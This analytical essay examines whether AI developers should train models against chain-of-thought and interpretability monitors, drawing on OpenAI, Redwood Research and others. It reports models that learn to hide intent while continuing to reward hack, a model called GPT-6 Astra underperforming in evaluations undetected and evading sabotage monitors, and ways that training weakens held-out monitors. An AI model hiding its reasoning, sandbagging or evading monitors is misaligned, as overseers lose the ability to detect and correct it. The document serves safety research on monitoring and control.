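OpenAI built an automatic system to detect this kind of exposure, ran it on past training runs, and found that some graders had seen the chain of thought. According to Redwood Research, which reviewed a draft of OpenAI's account before publication, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories for a model called GPT-5.4 Thinking. (A trajectory is the full record of one attempt at a task.)

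To check for damage, OpenAI compared scores from graders that could see the reasoning with scores from graders that couldn't, and found no clear difference. Its monitorability score also stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training for a related model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found no effect on the score. This is the closest thing to a control group in any of these disclosures, but OpenAI did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

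Redwood says that OpenAI's investigation removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying the models. Its remaining concern is a rare effect that the tests could easily miss. Suppose the policy mentions a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader lowers the reward only in those. Since 1.5% of trajectories were affected, that is about 1 in 67,000 of all trajectories (Redwood's figure of 1.5 in 10,000 is ten times too high). The policy could learn to stop mentioning the goal without changing the rest of its reasoning, which would leave the monitorability score the same.

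Even 1 in 67,000 can be a lot of training. Redwood guesses that the whole run might have involved ten trillion tokens, which would make that share about 150 million tokens. OpenAI ran experiments in which comparable pressure did not change certain properties of the reasoning, such as how confident it sounded, and all but one of these experiments affected more samples than the accidents had. But a habit of mentioning bad goals may be easier to lose than a general style, and Redwood would like experiments that test this directly. It estimates a roughly 3% chance that the accident suppressed this kind of evidence.

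Accepting these figures requires trusting OpenAI. The company edited its account to answer Redwood's most important questions but kept the scale of its training secret for commercial reasons. Redwood says the evidence would not convince a reader who assumed OpenAI was reporting selectively.

### The fall in monitorability with GPT-6 Astra

Until recently, OpenAI's own measurements gave little cause for concern. *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability*, from December 2025, measured how well a monitor could predict features of a model's behaviour, such as deception. It found that models that think for longer tend to be easier to monitor, and that reinforcement learning at the scale of the time didn't seem to reduce monitorability much. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good*, published a few months later, reached the conclusion in its title.

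GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It has more control over its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. Shorter reasoning doesn't seem to fully explain the drop, because Astra was less monitorable than Sol at most output lengths, according to the system card (OpenAI's technical report on the model) as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

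*Astra is hard to monitor* (2026) describes OpenAI's tests of Astra with and without an incentive to evade the monitor. When OpenAI pushed it to evade, Astra could deliberately underperform in evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past the internal monitors on sabotage tasks. OpenAI saw no evidence of reasoning hidden in unrelated text, and it infers that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, Astra has mainly lost the propensity to write down its reasoning when it doesn't need to, and monitors should still work on tasks where it does.

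Comparing the two finished models can't show how much of the drop came from the architecture, the training, or greater capability, because so much changed between them. OpenAI mentions improvements to Astra's alignment that range from the pre-training data to the grading during reinforcement learning. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra also uses looped Transformers, which pass activations through the same layers more than once before writing a token. A 100-layer model that goes through its layers three times can take 300 steps in sequence without writing anything, so fewer tasks require written reasoning. The safety experts who spoke to Fortune worried less about Astra itself than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further.

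The fall also makes some favourable results harder to interpret. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. Fewer flags could mean less misbehaviour, a monitor that misses more of it, or both. OpenAI has other evidence that Astra is better aligned, including tests of whether it stays within its authorised scope, and many harmful actions are visible without the reasoning. But to the extent that the monitor relied on the chain of thought, the lower number of flags overstates the improvement.

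OpenAI has made such trends easier to follow. It added results from its full set of monitorability tests to the system cards of four earlier models, from o3 to GPT-5.4 Thinking, and released data and code so that other developers can report comparable figures. Shared tests would reduce reliance on each company's choice of measurements, though companies would still test their own models.

### The case against a firm ban

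Korbak and colleagues want developers to measure monitorability, publish the results and take them into account when they train and deploy models. For example, a developer might go back to an earlier version of a model if monitorability declined during training. But they stop short of recommending that developers never train on the chain of thought.

Their reason is that some supervision of reasoning might make models substantially safer, which they consider plausible but far from clear. If it greatly improved a model's alignment and made the reasoning only slightly harder to monitor, a developer could reasonably accept the tradeoff. A firm commitment to preserve the chain of thought in its current form would rule out that tradeoff and might discourage research into whether it exists.

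Redwood Research has a different objection to focusing on a ban on grading the chain of thought. Companies train new models on the outputs of old ones, which can pass on reasoning that is already hard to monitor, and rewards for answers can also affect the reasoning. Redwood thinks both effects could easily matter more than the small amount of accidental grading at OpenAI. A company could therefore keep every grader from seeing the chain of thought and still end up with a model whose reasoning reveals little.

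## Which monitors to keep out of training

A ban on grading the chain of thought applies to every model. A developer who wants to decide case by case can derive a rule from the invented payoffs used earlier, where training against the monitor is worth 100 if the monitor stays valid and 10 if it doesn't, and keeping it out of training is worth 72 on average.

### The break-even rule

If *q* is the chance that the monitor stays valid under training, training is worth 10 + 90*q*. It beats holding out when

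*q* > (EU of holding out − value of training if invalid) / (value of training if valid − value of training if invalid).

Here that is (72 − 10)/90, which gives the threshold of about 0.69 mentioned earlier.

The threshold depends on the stakes. Suppose the outcome with an invalid monitor is 110 points worse than before, whichever act the developer chose, perhaps because the model will work in hospitals. If the monitor is invalid, training is then worth −100 and holding out −110. The average value of holding out falls to 61, and the threshold rises to 161/200, or about 0.81. The same monitor could therefore be worth training against in a small research model but not in a widely used one.

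The threshold also depends on how likely the monitor is to stay valid if the developer holds it out of training. The figure of 72 assumes a 90% chance. At 60%, holding the monitor out is worth only 48, and the threshold falls to 0.42. A developer who expects a new architecture to make the chain of thought less informative anyway therefore loses less by training on it, although the same architecture would probably lower *q* too.

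### When the chance is uncertain

Experiments are unlikely to give the developer an exact value for *q*. Suppose they show only that it is between 0.5 and 0.95, so training is worth between 55 and 95.5, while holding the monitor out is worth 72. A developer who uses the midpoint values training at about 75 and trains against the monitor. A developer who follows the max-min rule assumes the worst case, in which training is worth 55, and holds the monitor out. They decide differently on the same evidence because they have different attitudes to ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves.

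A further experiment to find *q* could be worthwhile. If *q* is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.95, training without knowing which is worth 75.25 points on average. A developer who finds out first can train if *q* is 0.95, for 95.5 points, and hold the monitor out if it is 0.5, for 72. That averages 83.75, so the experiment is worth up to 8.5 points. It would be worth nothing if both possible values were above 0.69, because the developer would train either way.

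### Five uses in order of pressure

A monitor exerts pressure when its scores make some models or responses more likely than others. The uses below are listed from least to most pressure.

| Use | What the scores affect |
|---|---|
| Never acted on | Nothing |
| Accepting or rejecting finished models | Which model the developer releases |
| Screening | Which responses the policy trains on |
| Penalty | How strongly each update favours or discourages a response |
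| Gradient through a probe | The direction in which each update moves the weights |

According to Wong and colleagues, screening reveals the least about the monitor to the policy, fixed penalties reveal more, and progressive penalties reveal the most. Altered preference labels are harder to rank because they exert more pressure with GRPO than with DPO.

This ranking assumes that the uses are otherwise similar. A light penalty for a few steps may do less damage than heavy screening over a long run. Enough reinforcement learning can teach a model to evade a monitor completely, so a developer would like to show that ordinary training applied less pressure than that. Schulz (2025) says in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* that nobody yet has a rigorous way to compare the two levels of pressure.

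The effect of training against a monitor can change within a run. *The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) quotes OpenAI's finding that adding a chain-of-thought monitor to the reward helped at first, making the model more capable without more hacking than the baseline. With further training, the model learned to hide its intent and continued to hack.

As with repaired training environments, any use of a monitor's findings that affects a model creates some pressure, but a monitor can't prevent harm if nobody acts on what it finds. Developers therefore have to choose which decisions justify that pressure, and the decision whether to release a model is a strong candidate.

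### Accepting or rejecting finished models

Suppose half of a developer's training runs produce bad models, and that bad models pass the monitor's test 10% of the time and good ones 95% of the time. (All figures in this example are invented.) Of 1,000 independent runs, 50 bad models and 475 good ones pass, so a passing model has a 9.5% chance of being bad. That chance stays the same no matter how many runs the developer has already rejected, because the rejected models don't affect the next run.

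Training against the test is different because it can turn a bad model that would fail into a bad model that passes. If half the models were bad and training taught them all to pass but changed nothing else, half of the passing models would be bad. MacDermott (2025), in *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, compares this to looking for a French speaker by asking people to translate one sentence. The test works well on random passers-by, but badly if you advertise the sentence and a large prize in advance, because people who speak no French can look up the answer.

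Rejection gives less protection when most runs are bad. If 90% of runs are bad, then out of 1,000 models, 90 bad ones and 95 good ones pass, so 49% of passing models are bad. The developer needs more than five runs on average to get one that passes, and the first three all fail 54% of the time. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, points out that a company may tolerate only a few discarded runs if each costs $10 billion.

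In practice, a developer whose model fails will probably look at what the monitor flagged, adjust the training and try again. This is in effect training against the monitor by hand, because the next model depends on the monitor's earlier results. The adjustment might remove the misbehaviour, or only the signs of it that the monitor detects. Suppose half of the runs are still bad after each adjustment, but the chance that a bad model passes doubles each time, from 10% to 20%, 40% and then 80%. A model that passes on the fourth attempt is then bad 46% of the time.

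MacDermott accepts that developers usually use earlier scores to choose their next attempt, but argues that overfitting to a validation test is still much less of a problem in practice than overfitting to a training objective. This is plausible because a developer makes far fewer adjustments than an optimiser does, though it depends on how many adjustments the developer makes and how closely those adjustments follow the monitor's findings.

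Runs can also fail for the same reason even if the developer adjusts nothing. According to the reply to MacDermott, the same people tend to come up with all the training methods, so each failure should lower their confidence in the rest. For example, a developer might think it equally likely that 50% or 90% of its runs are bad. If the first model passes, it has a 20% chance of being bad. If five models fail and the sixth passes, the sixth has a 42% chance of being bad, because the failures suggest that most runs are bad.

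The same post argues that training on the test can sometimes be better than rejection. By Bayes' theorem,

odds that a passing model is good = odds that any model is good × (pass rate of good models / pass rate of bad models).

In the first example, the odds before the test are 1 to 1 and the ratio of pass rates is 9.5, so about 90.5% of passing models are good. Training on the test might reduce the ratio to 1, making the test useless, but training would still be the better choice if it raised the share of good models above 90.5%. If 90% of runs are bad without this training, it only has to raise the share above 51%.

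The argument is correct, but a developer would need another way to measure the share of good models, because a test that every model passes can't show whether the training worked.

### Monitors in layers

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association of frontier AI developers, recommends chain-of-thought monitoring as one of several layers in its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026). Multiple layers help because one monitor can catch what another misses, but training against one monitor can undo much of that benefit.

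If two monitors each miss 10% of bad responses, and their misses are independent, together they miss 1%. These numbers are again invented. The table shows what happens if the developer trains against the first monitor and keeps the second in reserve.

| Situation | First monitor misses | Reserve misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| Training affects only the first | 60% | 10% | 6% |
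| Training affects both | 60% | 40% | 24% |

In the last row, the two monitors together miss more than either one did alone at the start, even if their misses are still independent. If the same responses get past both, the joint miss rate could be as high as 40%.

The reserve monitor can weaken in this way, as Wong and colleagues' held-out judges apparently did. This can happen even when the two monitors read different text, because safe-sounding habits can spread from a model's answers to its reasoning. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought* (Drori, Marks and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second route. A model writes its answer after its reasoning, so safe-looking reasoning makes a safe-looking answer more likely, and rewarding the answer also reinforces the reasoning. The researchers propose a countermeasure for each route.

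Training can still be worthwhile if it removes enough of the misbehaviour. Before training, 10 of 1,000 bad responses get past both monitors. If the joint miss rate rises to 6%, training has to cut the 1,000 bad responses to 166 or fewer for fewer than 10 to get through. At 24%, it has to cut them to 41 or fewer.

### A strict ban

Mowshowitz says developers should train only on a model's final output, never on how the model produced it or on any technique for analysing that process. He expects such training to disable the technique in the cases where developers most need it. He also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts favours both better-aligned thoughts and unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

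Under the break-even rule, a ban is right only if *q* is below the threshold for every monitor it covers. Expecting *q* to be that low for all of them seems too pessimistic. For example, Prasad and colleagues' hallucination probes remained useful after training, although they run on a frozen model, which makes them an easier case than a probe on the policy's own activations.

The OpenAI experiment that Mowshowitz discusses is also limited, because its monitor could read the model's reasoning but not its actions. The researchers chose this setup to isolate the effect on the reasoning. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises a comment by Josh Levy, who thinks this made evasion the easiest thing to learn, and that a monitor with access to both might have led to honest solutions. He may be right about that experiment, but Wong and colleagues' policy learned to evade its judges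 even though they could read everything it wrote.

A better argument for a ban is that developers can't be relied on to estimate *q* fairly. Training against a monitor makes a model look better immediately, but many of the long-term harms fall on other people, as Mowshowitz points out. A developer in a hurry therefore has a motive to overestimate *q*, whereas a ban doesn't require an estimate.

A clear rule also helps the staff who build the training software. Redwood Research attributes the exposure of Claude Opus 4's reasoning to Anthropic's unclear priorities about whether to avoid training on it. But the later exposures came from technical errors, so a ban also needs checks to enforce it.

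The Frontier Model Forum proposes a softer norm that developers should, all else being equal, prefer not to train chains of thought to "look nice". This leaves room for useful exceptions. But all else is rarely equal when a developer is tempted to train on the reasoning, so the norm may give little protection when it matters most.

Even a perfectly enforced ban has limits. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whom Mowshowitz quotes, agrees that it is probably better not to optimise the chain of thought, but warns that a sufficiently capable deceptive model could leave its deception out of the text.

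### Training under stated conditions

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for training against some monitors and keeping others out of training. Developers already train on imperfect measures, such as a judge's rating of an answer, and the paper argues that the results so far have been fairly good.

One of its conditions is that the monitors used in training should be accurate and different from each other. It cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained Claude 3.7 Sonnet to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. The model learned to evade a code monitor in one run and a reasoning monitor in another. When trained against both at once, it couldn't use its reasoning to succeed more often without triggering the reasoning monitor. This is encouraging, but a more capable model, or the same model trained for longer, might still evade both.

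Another condition is that the developer responds to misbehaviour with something more targeted than a penalty. For instance, a judge could describe the misbehaviour in general terms, and the developer could turn that description into a principle and train the model to reason about that principle. The model would then get no direct reward for lowering its monitor score, which should reduce its incentive to evade the monitor. The post presents this as a plausible idea and reports no experiment showing that it works.

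The proposal is also more favourable to training against careless work and reward hacking than to training against scheming, where a model secretly pursues its own aims. According to the post, a developer that catches a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

The weakest part of the post is its suggestion that a developer might be able to train against every available monitor if the monitors are varied enough. A commenter objects that developers need a held-out monitor to tell whether training produced good behaviour or hidden misbehaviour. The post's reply is that developers can also reason about which outcome a training set-up favours. Such reasoning helps them choose a set-up, but it's a poor substitute for measurement, particularly if the monitors share weaknesses that nobody has noticed.

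### Nanda's case for research

Nanda makes the narrower claim that researchers should find out whether developers of frontier models should train with interpretability tools. He doesn't know the answer himself. He was responding partly to criticism of Goodfire. In *Intentional design*, Goodfire describes its plans to use such tools to shape training.

His main argument is that some goals may be easier to specify using a model's internals than its behaviour. For example, a developer might want to reward a model for acting well for the right reasons, not because it knew someone was watching. Either motive could produce the same behaviour, so a reward based only on behaviour can't distinguish them.

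He also sees no fundamental reason to allow training on behaviour but forbid it on internals, since both involve imperfect measures. Bronson Schoen, a commenter, replies that after training on behaviour, a developer can still check the reasoning, and then the internals. If the developer trains on the internals and the bad signs disappear, there may be nothing left to check.

Nanda answers that "internals" covers many techniques. If training defeats a linear probe, a nonlinear probe or a probe for another concept may still work. This is a good reason not to treat all interpretability as a single monitor, but it doesn't show that a particular technique kept out of training would still work. He wants researchers to find out whether it would, and how much harder a probe is to defeat when the policy doesn't receive its gradient.

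He also doubts that developers would lose much at present, because he doesn't trust any existing lie detector and considers the use of interpretability in audits experimental. Under the break-even rule, a less useful reserve reduces the value of holding monitors out of training, which lowers the threshold for training on them. But a reserve may become more valuable as the tools improve, so a developer also has to consider how training now would affect later audits.

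Nanda thinks the immediate risk is small because adding these methods to a frontier company's training software would be difficult. One commenter disagrees and estimates that the work would take a few days at most. The risk therefore depends more on companies' choices than on engineering difficulty.

Schoen also objects that companies tend to adopt a useful technique unless someone has already shown that it causes evasion. Nanda replies that such a demonstration would be easy to produce, though he accepts that it might not change a company's practice. The earlier figure of 8.5 points assumed that the developer would keep the monitor out of training after a bad result. If a company would train against the monitor anyway, the experiment has no value for that decision, and publishing the method might even encourage its use. Nanda's case for research is strongest if companies commit in advance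 to stopping if they get a specified result.

### What to reserve

The evidence and arguments suggest four reasons to keep a monitor out of training:

- It is hard to replace. A developer can often refit a toxicity probe with new labels, but a new judge can't recover a plan that the model no longer writes down. Schulz's proposed safety case depends on this text. It argues first that a model can't cause a catastrophe without its chain of thought, and then that a monitor would catch any dangerous reasoning there.
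- It detects behaviour that the rest of the reward favours. Kaufmann and colleagues, whose abstract *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes, divide rewards for reasoning into those that support the reward for outputs, those unrelated to it and those in conflict with it. In their experiments, training with conflicting rewards made the reasoning harder to monitor.
- It reads features that the policy can change while the misbehaviour continues, such as the wording of its reasoning or its own activations.
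- The developer has no independent way to check the behaviour.

The table applies these reasons to five monitors. The answers are judgments, and some would change with the training set-up.

| Monitor | Hard to replace? | Does the reward favour what it detects? | Can the score change while the behaviour stays the same? | Is it the main check? | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought judge for reward hacking | Yes | Yes | Yes | For intent, yes | Reserve |
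| Deception probe on the policy's activations | Probably | Sometimes | Yes | Often | Reserve |
| Hallucination probe on a frozen copy | No | Usually not | Only if the text changes | No | Train, and check facts separately |
| Toxicity classifier of outputs | No | Usually not | To some extent | No | Train, and have people read a sample |
| Hidden tests for code | No | Yes | Rarely | Often | Use some in training and reserve others |

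A developer should also consider what else training against a monitor might affect. Nanda speculates that using a model's internals in training to improve coding style would do little harm to audits, but that using them to prevent reward hacking might make deception in general harder to detect. A reward-hacking probe may therefore be worth keeping out of training even if it is easy to replace, because training against it could also make a deception probe less accurate, and the deception probe may be much harder to replace.

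Hidden tests are the easiest of the five to divide. A developer can write 20 tests for a problem, use 10 in the reward and reserve the other 10, which will still catch a program that works only on the first 10. A chain of thought can't be divided this way, because even if a developer trains against one judge and reserves another, both read the same reasoning. If the model stops writing down its intentions, neither judge can detect them.
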